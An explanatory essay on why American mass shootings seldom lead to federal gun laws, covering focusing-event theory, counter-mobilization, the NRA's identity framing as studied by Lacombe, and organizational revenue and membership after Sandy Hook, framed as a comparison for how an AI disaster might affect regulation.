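# Mass shootings, the mobilization of gun-rights supporters, and whether an AI disaster could do the same

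## Why disasters are expected to change policy, and how American gun politics works

Americans have long disagreed over how far government should restrict buying, owning and carrying firearms. The dispute is most intense after mass shootings, in which an attacker shoots many people in one place. After many of these shootings, the gun-control coalition (the organizations, politicians and citizens who seek stricter gun laws) has demanded new laws, while people in the gun-rights coalition (the organizations, companies, politicians and gun owners who oppose stricter laws) have joined organizations, given money and bought more guns. Congress has seldom passed a stricter law afterwards. People who expect a visible AI disaster to bring strict AI laws are relying on the general idea that disasters lead to reform, and American mass shootings are among the hardest cases for that idea.

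Mass shootings account for a small part of gun deaths, and their political weight comes from the attention they draw. In *Disarmed*, a study of why the United States had no mass movement for gun control, Goss (2006) counts more than 336,000 Americans who died by gunfire between 1992 and 2001. The three dozen "rampage" shootings that received wide media coverage between 1997 and 2001 killed 139 people.

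### Why a disaster might open the way to reform

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on why the US government takes up some problems and not others. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely reported event that draws public and official attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes Kingdon's model, which has three streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, policies that advocates offer as solutions, and politics, meaning the party balance, the interest groups and the national mood. When someone joins the streams, a window for passing a law opens briefly. In the gun case, the problem might be a school shooting, the policy a background-check bill written years earlier, and the politics the number of senators willing to vote for it. A shooting directly affects the problem stream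 but does not provide the Senate votes needed to pass the bill.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland turned the idea into something researchers could test and compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called an event a *potential* focusing event if it is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. His best-known example of an event that changed policy is the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

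Mass shootings fit most of this definition, though "relatively rare" is doubtful for the United States. They fit less well with the expectation that such events change policy. DeLeo and colleagues use school shootings as their example of events that seize the agenda but do not often change policy. They argue that on a bitterly contested issue, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to leave the other side less room. After a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, each camp used the shooting to promote a policy it had ready. Some people called for background checks on private sales at gun shows, and others for letting people carry guns on campus for self-protection.

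The oil spill also differed from mass shootings in that few ordinary voters stood to lose anything from the law that followed. The 1990 law required double hulls, which gave tanker owners reason to resist it, whereas gun laws can affect the tens of millions of Americans who own guns.

### Why it may rouse the opponents instead

Counter-mobilization is organizing, donating, buying or voting by people who fear that an event will bring a policy they oppose. The usual explanation for it is threat mobilization, the tendency of people to act more readily to avoid a loss than to win a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this asymmetry in experiments on choices about money. Applied to gun laws, the argument is roughly that a supporter of a rifle ban hopes for a slightly safer country, a benefit spread over everyone, while an owner of such a rifle expects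 to lose something he has paid for and may rely on.

Research on social movements only partly supports the idea that threats mobilize people. Ramos (2008), in *Opportunity for Whom?*, cites several studies in which the threat of repression, or of losing power and resources, increased mobilization. He also cites Doug McAdam's work on Black civil rights activism, which grew as the political system opened up and repression eased, and he concludes that the literature does not settle whether closing or opening opportunities matters more. Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, notes work by other sociologists on how people need a convincing account of who is to blame before they mobilize. On that view, a shooting would not mobilize gun owners unless someone convinced them that a law was coming and explained what they would lose.

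The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg offered a fuller account in a 1996 article on movements and countermovements. They expected a countermovement to appear when a movement shows signs of success, when its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and when the threatened people can find political allies. A mass shooting can produce signs of success for gun-control supporters within days, as presidents promise laws and legislators introduce bills. Their opponents then have more to fear as the chances of reform improve. The theory can be tested, because it implies that counter-mobilization should follow the perceived chance of a new law more closely than the number of dead.

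In *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, Laschever and Meyer (2021) followed 26 gun-control and 29 gun-rights groups from 1945 to 2015. Groups on both sides grew during policy fights and after focusing events, but the gun-rights groups, which had steadier revenue, kept their growth for longer. So the two sides may differ less in whether they react than in whether they still have members and money two years later.

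Political scientists who write about guns usually start from a cycle that Robert Spitzer described. Spitzer (2024), in the ninth edition of *The Politics of Gun Control*, who says he belongs both to the National Rifle Association and to the Brady Campaign, its old opponent, calls the stages outrage, action and reaction. A horrifying shooting causes outrage. Gun-control supporters use it to press for laws in Congress and the states. The gun-rights coalition then fights the proposals, and the net change in policy is usually marginal. Goss (2004), in *Policy, Politics, and Paradox*, adds what the reaction tends to consist of: the argument that a modest rule is the first step toward confiscation or tyranny. In a 1996 survey that she cites, 57 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that handgun registration would lead the government to try to confiscate the guns. If a listener accepts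 that argument, a small loss becomes a large one, and the threat grows with it. (The NRA also appealed to gun owners' sense of who they are.)

Spitzer's cycle of outrage, action and reaction describes events well, but it is a loose theory because the same sequence can end with a law passing or failing. Blackman (2014), presenting the article *The Shooting Cycle*, emphasizes fading emotion more than the reaction. In his account, opposition to reform grows, but support also drifts back to its level before the tragedy.

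### Federal law, the states and the organizations

The Second Amendment to the Constitution protects a right "to keep and bear arms", which the Supreme Court has read since 2008 as an individual right. Many in the gun-rights coalition see gun ownership as a constitutional liberty and a means of self-defense, and argue that new rules burden lawful owners while criminals ignore them. Gun-control supporters point to death rates. Goss reports that in 1997 Americans died by gunfire at thirty-four times the British rate. Congress has acted on gun policy only a few times.

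| Year | Federal measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Gun Control Act | Required dealers to hold federal licenses, ended most mail-order sales and barred felons and some other people from buying guns |
| 1986 | Firearm Owners Protection Act | Loosened the 1968 rules, limited inspections of dealers and forbade a national registry of gun owners, but closed the civilian market to newly made machine guns |
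| 1993 | Brady Act | Imposed a five-day wait and a background check on handgun buyers; in 1998 an instant check, covering rifles and shotguns too, replaced the wait |
| 1994 | Assault weapons ban | Stopped the sale of many new semiautomatic guns with military-style features, and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds |
| 2004 | End of the 1994 ban | The ban lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it |
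| 2022 | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act | Added checks of juvenile records for buyers under 21 and funded state crisis-intervention and mental-health programs |

Most of the restrictions can be traced to shootings, but the delay between shooting and law varied widely. The 1968 Act followed the killings of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert Kennedy within months. The Brady Act is named for James Brady, the White House press secretary wounded in the 1981 attempt to kill President Reagan, and it became law twelve years after that shooting. The 1994 ban came five years after a man with an AK-47 killed five children in a schoolyard in Stockton, California. The theory that policy windows close quickly explains the 1968 and 2022 laws much better than the Brady Act. But DeLeo and colleagues report research in which windows open through accumulated experience, and seldom through one event.

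The Senate is the main obstacle to stricter federal gun laws. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that the House, the president and most of the Senate support. Each state has two senators, which gives thinly populated rural states, where gun ownership is common, more weight than their populations would. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook shooting, 54 senators voted to extend background checks to more private sales, and the proposal failed. In June 2022, 65 voted for the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which tightened some federal gun rules. On the same day, the Supreme Court loosened gun restrictions by striking down New York's law on permits to carry a handgun.

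States make most American gun laws, and those laws vary widely. Spitzer compares Virginia with New York at the time of the Virginia Tech attack. The attacker bought his two handguns legally in Virginia, where the only obstacle he met was a limit of one handgun purchase a month. New York would have required fingerprints, an extensive background check that included interviews with acquaintances, and the approval of a local judge.

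The National Rifle Association (NRA), a membership organization founded in 1871, has long been the best-known gun-rights group, and it spent more than $31 million supporting Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Financial and legal troubles have since weakened it, and smaller groups such as the National Association for Gun Rights and Gun Owners of America compete with it for supporters. The Brady Campaign led the gun-control side in the 1990s. The largest gun-control groups today are Everytown for Gun Safety and Giffords, which both took their present form after Sandy Hook. Giffords was co-founded by Gabrielle Giffords, who survived a gunshot to the head in 2011 while a member of Congress.

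Four school shootings come up often in research on the aftermath of such attacks. The death counts below include only victims who died in the attack on the school, not the attackers.

| Date | Place | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20, 1999 | Columbine High School, Colorado | 13 | The Senate approved a gun-control bill, which died in the House |
| December 14, 2012 | Sandy Hook Elementary School, Connecticut | 26 | President Obama made gun laws a priority; the background-check vote fell six short |
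| February 14, 2018 | Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Parkland, Florida | 17 | Surviving students led national protests, and Florida tightened its own law |
| May 24, 2022 | Robb Elementary School, Uvalde, Texas | 21 | Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act a month later |

### How researchers measure a reaction

Gun sales, donations and memberships rise and fall for many reasons, so a rise after a shooting is, on its own, weak evidence that the shooting caused it. Researchers mostly use two methods to isolate the shooting's effect.

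Suppose a gunman attacks a school in State A. In the month before, 1,000 people in State A joined a gun-rights organization, and in the month after, 1,300 did. In State B, where no attack took place, the figure went from 800 to 900. Difference-in-differences compares the change in places hit by an event with the change over the same time in places not hit:

(1,300 − 1,000) − (900 − 800) = 200

The method gives an estimate of 200 extra members due to the shooting. This assumes that State A would also have gained 100 members without the attack, which nobody can check directly. If a researcher instead assumes that both states would have grown by the same percentage, State B's 12.5 percent growth implies 125 new members in State A, and the estimate falls to 175. National news coverage is a bigger problem because it can also raise membership in State B. If 60 of State B's 100 extra members joined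 because they saw the attack on television, ordinary growth was only 40, and the true effect in State A is 260. Difference-in-differences therefore tends to understate reactions that spread across the whole country.

Regression discontinuity in time needs no untouched state. It looks for a jump in a daily series on the day of the event. Add the two states together and count the joiners day by day. Before the attack the number creeps up from 58 to 62. Afterwards it starts at 85 and slides back to 62 within a month. The researcher fits one line to the days before and another to the days after:

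y = a + b·t + τ·D + c·t·D + error

In this equation, y is the number of joiners, t is the number of days since the attack (negative before it), and D is 0 before the attack and 1 after it. The old trend's value on the day of the attack is a, which is 62, and τ is the jump, 85 − 62 = 23 joiners a day. The slope before the attack is b, and c is the change in slope after it.

The jump estimates the effect for the first days only, and it includes the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy*, used daily data in this way and argued that the timing of shootings is as good as random. As a check, they ran the same analysis on searches for unrelated words such as "recycling", which a shooting should not affect.

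Both methods can mismeasure threat mobilization. If gun owners respond to a president's speech three weeks after the attack, a test for a jump on the day of the attack will miss their response, and a monthly comparison will count it as an effect of the shooting.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who describe the aftermath of mass shootings often don't distinguish between the claims that reform failed, that opponents mobilized, and that their mobilizing caused the failure. Either of the first two could be true without the other, and both could be true without the third.

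Gun reform mostly failed in Congress between 1994 and 2022. Merry (2023), in *The prospects for gun policy change following mass shootings*, calls the 2022 Act the first significant federal gun legislation since the 1990s and doubts that it marks a lasting change in how the political system responds to mass shootings. However, some states and several other countries did pass strict laws after a massacre.

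Opponents of gun control can mobilize by joining groups, giving money, buying guns or voting, and a shooting may increase some of these and not others. Reny and colleagues found that after heavily publicized shootings, internet searches and online discussion rose on both sides. Petition signing and donations to political action committees, the registered bodies that raise and spend money on elections, rose only on the gun-control side. These results do not fit the common view that gun owners are the ones who take political action after a shooting.

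It is hardest to establish that mobilization caused the failure, because there are several other serious explanations. Wozniak (2015) attributes the inaction after Sandy Hook to a partisan split in opinion, with legislators following their own constituents rather than the national majority. Goss argues in *Disarmed* that scholars have explained the strength of the gun-rights side but neglected the weakness of the gun-control side. Most Americans told pollsters that they wanted stricter laws, but they did not organize in large numbers to get them. In her 2004 essay, she also cites the many points at which a bill can be blocked in the American system. Each of these could have stopped a law even if no gun owner had joined a gun-rights group or given more to one.

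To show that counter-mobilization decided the 2013 vote, a researcher would need evidence that it changed enough senators' votes to account for the six-vote shortfall. A first step would be to compare senators of the same party whose states saw large and small surges in mobilization. But this comparison could miss part of the gun-rights coalition's influence. A senator might vote no because he remembers what happened to colleagues in earlier elections, even if his state saw no new surge.

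## How gun ownership became a political identity

Senators have reason to fear gun owners only if they write, give money and vote as gun owners, and many do none of this. In *Firepower* (2021), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues that the NRA spent decades turning gun ownership into a social identity, a group membership that people regard as part of who they are. He argues that its main technique was identity framing, which means presenting a policy as an attack on who people are rather than as a rule about an object. A gun owner who sees a background-check bill this way believes there is more at stake than the few minutes a check takes.

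### The NRA before and after Cincinnati

The NRA began as a shooting organization. According to Bunk's *The Rise of the NRA*, veterans founded it in 1871 because Union officers had worried about their soldiers' poor marksmanship in the Civil War. Between the world wars, the federal government provided NRA members with 200,000 rifles. In 1934 the NRA opened a legislative division, which mailed members alerts about gun bills, but it had no official lobbyists until the 1970s.

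In *Gun Crusaders*, the sociologist Scott Melzer (2009) describes a split inside the NRA by the 1960s. An "Old Guard" of sportsmen ran the organization and cared most about hunting and competitive shooting. A smaller group of hard-liners, led by Harlon Carter, a former head of the Border Patrol, believed the Second Amendment ruled out any gun control. Lee Harvey Oswald, who was accused of killing President Kennedy in 1963, had bought his rifle through an advertisement in the NRA's magazine. After the assassination, Franklin Orth, the NRA's top officer, publicly supported some new controls, which the hard-liners opposed.

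In the mid-1970s the NRA's Old Guard considered moving the headquarters to Colorado, partly to get away from lobbying in Washington. In 1976 it fired several dozen employees who sided with the hard-liners. At the 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, the hard-liners coordinated by walkie-talkie, used parliamentary procedure to force votes, and replaced every top official but one. The members also stopped the move to Colorado and gave themselves more power over the leadership. Harlon Carter became executive vice president, the most powerful post. The old headquarters sign had advertised safety education, marksmanship training and recreation. A later one carried the Second Amendment's words on the right to bear arms but left out the militia clause.

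The 1977 Cincinnati revolt does more to explain why the NRA became less willing to compromise than why gun owners felt they belonged together. Lacombe finds that NRA members were already sending Congress more letters than gun-control supporters did in the 1930s, and appeals to gun owners' identity appeared in the NRA's magazine decades before the revolt. But after 1977, leaders who might have accepted a modest law no longer ran the organization.

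### Eight decades of editorials

Lacombe's main evidence is the editorials that NRA leaders published in the magazine *American Rifleman* between 1930 and 2008. Libraries had digitized little of the magazine. In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, *What can we learn from decades of NRA editorials* (2018), he described borrowing issues from 55 or 60 of the 79 years through his university library. He then spent about a week at NRA headquarters photographing the missing issues, and software turned the images into text.

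To find the editorials about gun control, he used topic modeling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. According to *Coding Rules and Examples*, the online appendix to *Firepower*, he kept an editorial if gun-control topics made up at least two-thirds of it, which left 422 of 872. He then coded each one yes or no on several questions, including whether the writer praised gun owners or disparaged supporters of regulation, whether the writer described gun rights as under threat, whether the writer asked readers to act, and whether the writer framed a law in terms of gun owners' lives and values.

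A hypothetical bill to ban a certain rifle shows how Lacombe codes editorials for identity frames. An editorial that argues only that the ban would not reduce crime, or complains only about extra paperwork, has no identity frame. Lacombe codes an identity frame if the editorial argues that the ban would leave readers less able to protect their families, or that the paperwork would lead to confiscation, even if it also makes the argument about crime.

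He summarized most of the results for Good Authority (2017), a political science site. The 80 percent figure below comes from a news item by his university's Institute for Policy Research, *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners* (2018).

| Texts, 1930–2008 | What Lacombe looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NRA editorials | Regulation framed as an attack on gun owners' identities | Nearly three-quarters |
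| NRA editorials | Promotion of a political group identity for gun owners | 80 percent |
| NRA political appeals | Gun owners' identities under threat from regulation | About two-thirds |
| Letters against gun control | Identity language | Nearly two-thirds |
| Letters for gun control | Identity language | Far fewer than half |

The editorial writers most often called gun owners law-abiding, peaceable and patriotic. Lacombe points out that most of the words they favored have no inherent connection with guns. They described supporters of regulation with words such as "fanatic" and "Communist". In July 2002 Wayne LaPierre, who ran the NRA as executive vice president from 1991 to 2024, wrote against a bill on sales at gun shows. He contrasted "peaceable Americans" with "our enemies" and asked readers to contact Congress.

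A research assistant recoded a tenth of the documents and agreed with Lacombe 86 percent of the time. Two people coding at random would have agreed about 48 percent of the time. Lacombe reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, which means the pair covered 38 of the 52 points between chance and perfect agreement. The check shows that two people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules measure identity. Many gun owners would call the argument about protecting one's family practical, and a stricter definition of identity would give a lower figure than three-quarters.

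The appendix also contains a test of when editorial writers asked readers to act. Lacombe estimated the probability p that an editorial included a call to action:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.007 + 1.975·threat + 0.439·identity language + 0.627·policy discussion

Each variable is 1 if the editorial has the feature and 0 if not. For an editorial that discusses policy and uses identity language but describes no threat, the right-hand side is −1.941 and p is about 13 percent. Adding a threat raises the right-hand side to 0.034 and p to about 51 percent. NRA leaders were therefore more likely to ask for action when they described a danger, while the estimate for identity language, such as praise for gun owners, is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits threat mobilization, although it concerns what the leaders wrote and not what their readers did.

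### Did gun owners borrow the NRA's words?

To see how gun owners argued, Lacombe collected more than 3,200 letters about guns published in the *New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* and the *Arizona Republic* over the same years as the editorials. Opponents of regulation often wrote about "us gun owners" and described themselves much as the NRA did. Supporters of regulation rarely wrote as members of a group. When they used identity language, they were usually describing the NRA as a villain.

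The NRA could have created the resemblance by copying its members, so Lacombe checked which came first. The sociologist David Yamane reports in *On “The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners” by the National Rifle Association*, on Gun Culture 2.0, that the flattering descriptions appeared in the editorials before they appeared in gun owners' letters. When the editorials' themes changed, the letters' themes changed too.

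The timing is evidence against the idea that the NRA only echoed its members, but it does not rule out a common source, such as a politician's speech or another gun magazine. NRA leaders worked on gun politics full time and would probably have picked up a new argument before the average letter writer did. Lacombe himself thinks the NRA borrowed themes from rural life and military service and contributed by combining and spreading them.

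Letters to newspapers are also an odd sample, because they come from educated, politically active people and editors decide which ones to print. Goss and Lacombe (2023), in *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around*, reply that earlier researchers found editors trying to print a representative selection, and that the trends look much the same in all four papers. This supports their counts of letters better than their conclusions about vocabulary, since someone trying to persuade strangers in a newspaper has good reason to call himself a law-abiding citizen, even if he talks differently at the shooting range.

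Lacombe's original study stops in 2008, just before the balance of letters to newspapers changed. Goss and Lacombe extended the collection through 2019, for a total of 5,179 letters. Until the mid-2000s, letters against gun control outnumbered letters for it by two or three to one. By about 2010 the ratio had generally reversed. Surveys from 2017 and 2018 also found gun-control supporters ahead of opponents in contacting elected officials, which they had not been in 1996. The pro-gun writers may have moved to online forums. Goss and Lacombe doubt this because conservatives and moderates still read newspapers, though people can read a paper without writing to it.

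Many of the newer letters for gun control responded to mass shootings or to state laws that allowed guns in more places, and more of their writers blamed Republicans. The increase began before Everytown and Giffords existed in their present form. Supporters of regulation therefore seem to have mobilized partly through their party identity and without much direction from a gun-control organization. The gun-rights coalition's advantage in identity, clear in the older letters, may have shrunk by the time of Sandy Hook.

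### Owning a gun and being a gun owner

If identity matters apart from ownership, two neighbors with the same rifle should behave differently when one seldom thinks about it and the other hears criticism of gun owners as criticism of himself. In *Gun Ownership as a Social Identity*, Lacombe, Howat and Rothschild (2019) adapted questions psychologists use to measure attachment to a group and analyzed two surveys. One was their own, run on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and the other came from the Pew Research Center's polling of gun owners.

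People who had contact with the NRA or took part in social activities involving guns identified more strongly as gun owners. Those with a stronger identity were more opposed to gun regulation, considered the issue more important and were more likely to act on it. Lacombe and colleagues found these differences even after accounting for whether people owned a gun.

However, the surveys don't show whether the NRA strengthened its members' identity or people who already felt strongly about guns sought out the NRA. To find out, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they joined. The appendix to *Firepower* also analyzes about 1,200 gun owners in the Pew data and finds that conservatives, Republicans and evangelical Christians had stronger gun identities. Together, the factors in the analysis explained about 18 percent of the variation in the strength of gun identity.

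Most gun owners do not belong to the NRA, which also limits how much its messages can explain. *The descriptive epidemiology of brand-specific gun ownership in the US* reports a 2019 survey in which between 11 and 26 percent of owners were members, depending on the kind of gun they owned. Jews for the Preservation of Firearms Ownership (JPFO), a gun-rights group, cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 32 percent of Democrats and people leaning Democratic owned a gun or lived with someone who did. *The New Gun-Owning Bogeyman* (2024), a commentary on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, dismisses as silly the idea that 80 to 100 million owners share one culture. The survey evidence is compatible with that objection, because the researchers measured how much owners differ in their attachment to guns.

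### From a shooting to a call to Congress

Lacombe argues that a shooting leads to a proposed law, gun owners come to see it as an attack on them, and they act. Events in the months after Sandy Hook followed this sequence closely.

Five days after the shooting, President Obama asked Vice President Biden to prepare proposals by January. The NRA said almost nothing for four days, then promised "meaningful contributions" to preventing another such attack.

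On December 21, a week after the shooting, LaPierre gave the NRA's main response in Washington and took no questions. He asked Congress to pay for an armed police officer in every school, and argued that only "a good guy with a gun" could stop a bad guy with a gun. He blamed violent video games, gun-free school zones and the news media, which he accused of demonizing lawful gun owners. The speech contains the same virtuous group and hostile outsiders that Lacombe found in his archive, which ends four years earlier, so it is a small independent check on the pattern. But supporters could accept the proposal for school police without any feeling about gun owners as a group.

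Gun-control supporters saw the proposal as a diversion. Lacombe similarly said in the CJR interview that the NRA could lose the later debate over arming teachers and still benefit, because time spent on it was time not spent on stricter gun laws.

The Senate's background-check proposal of April 2013 prohibited a national gun registry, but opponents warned that it would lead to one. They argued that nobody could enforce checks on private sales without records of who owned which gun. Gun owners who already feared confiscation could therefore see the bill as an attack on them. Lacombe reports that during the debate, NRA members' letters and calls to Congress far outnumbered those from the other side. This seems to conflict with the reversal in newspaper letters around 2010. Perhaps the NRA could still get many members to write and call about a particular vote after it had lost its lead in everyday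 debate.

Lacombe's evidence is weakest on whether the NRA's framing caused its members to contact Congress. He shows that the NRA framed laws as attacks and that its members contacted Congress more than other gun owners did, but he can't show what those members would have done after a drier message about enforcement costs. A better test would be an experiment that randomly gave gun owners different messages about the same bill and then counted who contacted Congress.

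The NRA did not reject new regulation after every shooting. After a gunman killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, it said it was open to regulating bump stocks, devices that let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. It tied this to a law that would make every state honor other states' concealed-carry permits, which would loosen gun rules much more than regulating bump stocks would tighten them. After the Parkland shooting four months later, Lacombe, who had joined the NRA for his research, received many emails saying gun rights were "under attack" and asking for money.

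### Gun owners' own reasons

Many gun owners would say that they oppose these laws for good reasons and didn't need anyone to give them an identity first. Some readers of Yamane's blog responded to Lacombe's research this way. One suggested that attacks on gun ownership had forced owners to band together, and that drivers would do the same if the government tried to legislate today's cars out of existence. This explanation reverses Lacombe's emphasis, since it holds gun-control supporters mainly responsible for creating the identity.

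Some of the hostility is real. In 2023 Quentin Young, the editor of the news site Colorado Newsline, called on readers to shame "gun extremists". NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm, replied with *Columnist thinks gun owners can be shamed out of their rights* (2023), which widened Young's target from extremists to gun owners in general. Much of the older record may follow the same pattern, with the NRA magnifying proposals and insults that it did not invent.

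Self-defense gives gun owners a personal stake that doesn't depend on belonging to a group. Yamane, Ivory and Yamane (2019), in *The Rise of Self-Defense in Gun Advertising*, found that advertisements in *American Rifleman* shifted from hunting and target shooting toward personal protection between 1918 and 2017. A new law may take away part of a target shooter's hobby, but it may make someone who relies on a gun for protection feel less safe at home. As more people owned guns for self-defense, gun owners could therefore have become quicker to mobilize even if the editorials had never changed. The two explanations are hard to separate because Lacombe's coding counts appeals to self-defense as identity frames.

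The committed NRA members Melzer interviewed gave reasons of principle, saying that an armed population protects every other freedom against a tyrannical government and that people should rely on themselves. Melzer thinks that worry about the declining status of conservative white men underlies these beliefs, though the members might well reject that explanation. His interviews are good evidence of what members believe, but his account of why they believe it rests more on interpretation.

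Gun-rights supporters acting on principle would be expected to oppose a law aimed at gun owners outside their own group, while those acting on group loyalty might accept it. In 1967 California banned carrying loaded guns in public, mainly in response to armed patrols by the Black Panther Party. The NRA, still under the Old Guard, supported the law. JPFO now cites the law to argue that gun rights are civil rights for everyone, and points to the National African American Gun Association, which has more than 45,000 members.

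## Membership of gun organizations after mass shootings

Membership in gun organizations is one of the better signs of whether a reaction to a mass shooting lasts, because dues help pay for lobbyists and lawyers long after news coverage ends, whereas a gun owner who phones a senator may never call again. Outsiders mostly have to infer membership numbers from the organizations' finances.

The broadest evidence comes from *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, Eulalie Laschever and David Meyer's long study of gun-control and gun-rights groups, which combined news accounts, government records and opinion polls with data on the organizations' resources. Earlier theorists had treated movements and their opponents as roughly symmetrical. The study found that this symmetry held only for the first reaction, because gun-control groups needed public attention to keep what they had gained, while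 gun-rights groups had steadier revenue and depended on attention far less.

Laschever's doctoral dissertation, *Opposing Movement Strategy, Critical Events, and Policy Change* (2017), shows where some of that steadiness came from. An NRA membership cost $40 for a year or $1,500 for life and came with a magazine, an insurance plan for gun owners, and discounts on hotels and rental cars. At the annual meetings she attended in 2015 and 2016, Wayne LaPierre called the oldest and youngest life members to the stage, and both times the youngest was a baby a few months old. People who join for the magazine or as a family custom have reason to keep paying when no shooting is in the news. Their dues probably also help the NRA keep people who join in a rush after a shooting, by paying for the staff and mailings needed to keep asking them to renew.

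### Four organizations after Sandy Hook

Laschever used tax filings to follow two large organizations on each side of the gun debate through the years around Sandy Hook. Everytown was called Mayors Against Illegal Guns until December 2013. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group much smaller than the NRA, works mainly through lawsuits.

| Total revenue, $ millions | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | Change, 2011–14 |
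|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | +37% |
| Everytown | 6.6 | 12.0 | 37.0 | 46.1 | +600% |
| NRA | 259.1 | 315.7 | 407.3 | 374.3 | +44% |
| Second Amendment Foundation | 6.3 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 | +9% |

All four organizations grew, but the percentages don't show how unequal they were in size. The NRA's revenue was $115 million higher in 2014 than in 2011. That increase was more than twice the combined 2014 revenue of the Brady Campaign and Everytown.

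The two gun-rights groups also differed from each other, and the Second Amendment Foundation lost most of its gains within a year. Everytown, a gun-control group, kept growing. Laschever concludes that an organization's existing structure mattered more than which side it was on. This fits the longer study's emphasis on stable revenue, because Everytown had a steady source in Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York who led it. He paid for a $12 million advertising campaign in March 2013 and pledged another $50 million in April 2014.

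Sandy Hook happened in mid-December 2012, so only the last two and a half weeks of that year's figures can reflect it. The NRA's revenue rose by $57 million in 2012, a presidential election year, and most of that money had probably arrived before the shooting. The $92 million increase in 2013 is better evidence of the shooting's effect. The volunteer figures are weaker evidence, since the number the NRA reported rose by nearly 25,000 in 2012 and by only 116 in 2013.

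### How each side used the shootings

Laschever also coded 1,766 press communications that the four groups issued from 2011 to 2014, noting which fights they took up and whether they were promoting their own goals or blocking their opponents'.

After the January 2011 shooting in Tucson, Arizona, that wounded Gabrielle Giffords, Michael Bloomberg's group of mayors sent a truck around the country for two months with a clock counting Americans killed by guns since the attack. The Second Amendment Foundation answered with its own bus tour, "Guns Save Lives". Laschever counted 81 fights that the mayors' group took up in the first half of 2011 and nine in the second half.

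The gun-rights groups had already turned defensive after the July 2012 shooting in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, and Sandy Hook pushed them further. In the first half of 2013 the NRA and the Second Amendment Foundation more than doubled the attention they gave to building support nationally. They seldom discussed particular Senate bills and instead warned that background checks and rifle bans in general would lead to registration and then confiscation, a threat that could outlast the vote on any one bill. They kept this up through 2014, when the danger of a new federal law had largely passed. In early 2013 the NRA devoted about 30 percent of its national movement-building to its own programs and goals, such as armed guards in schools.

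Gun-control groups have fewer good options after a shooting. The Brady Campaign and the mayors' group both called for action within hours of Sandy Hook, and Laschever notes that a group moving this fast risks looking callous. Alan Gottlieb, who founded the Second Amendment Foundation, called the practice "dancing in blood". Bloomberg replied that people had also called it too soon after Columbine, Virginia Tech, Tucson and Aurora. Timing mattered to both men because attention fades, which hurts the side that needs a new law and helps the side defending existing ones.

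After Columbine, Handgun Control, Inc., then the leading gun-control organization, failed to get Congress to extend background checks at gun shows. By 2001 the attention and donations were gone. Without steady funding, the group merged with the Million Mom March, a newer grassroots group, and took the name Brady Campaign.

Press releases record what the organizations wanted people to hear, but they can't show why anyone joined. Someone who joined the NRA in January 2013 might have been responding to its warnings, President Obama's gun-control proposals, or a friend's encouragement.

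### What can confirm the NRA's surge?

In the week after Sandy Hook, an unnamed NRA source told Fox News that the organization had gained an average of 8,000 new members a day. *NRA sees rise in membership after Connecticut school shooting* (now dated 2015 online) reports that the source relied on an internal memo from the NRA's membership division and that the surge was much larger than earlier ones. The article gives no figure for an ordinary day, which is a serious gap because a large organization is always recruiting. If a quarter of four million members let their memberships lapse each year, the NRA would need about 2,700 new ones a day to stay level.

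Another figure in circulation, about 100,000 new members in a month, averages about 3,300 a day. Both claims could be true if the rush was short. A week at 8,000 a day would add 56,000 members, leaving 44,000 for the rest of the month, or about 1,900 a day.

Tax filings can't show which figure is right. At $40 each, 100,000 annual members bring in $4 million, and a full month at 8,000 a day would bring in $9.6 million. The NRA's total revenue, which includes money other than dues, rose by $92 million in 2013, an increase large enough to include either amount. Even dues alone are only a rough guide to the number of members, because one life membership brings in as much as 37 annual ones.

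Audited magazine circulation is closer to a head count, since members get a magazine and an outside auditor checks how many copies go out. If 240,000 people had joined in a month and stayed, circulation should have risen by about that number over the following months. It would have risen by less if old members were leaving at the same time, and the audit would not show how many had left. Circulation is also a worse guide to recent years. The NRA cut its spending on publications in 2024, according to The Independent, so fewer magazines need not mean fewer members.

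NRA membership very likely surged to some extent, given how much the group's revenue grew in 2013. But the daily figure is still an anonymous claim from inside the NRA, which had good reason to look as strong as possible that week.

### Why gun-control groups had so few members

Gun-control groups had far fewer members for most of the period. Goss estimated in *Disarmed* that they had at most 268,000 in the early 2000s, counting 218,000 in the two main national organizations and a generous 50,000 in all the state groups. The NRA had about four million, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving had claimed 3.2 million in 1995. Goss doubts that the United States had a gun-control movement. Of 3,247 *New York Times* stories about gun control between 1958 and 2000, only 13 percent mentioned citizens taking action on the issue.

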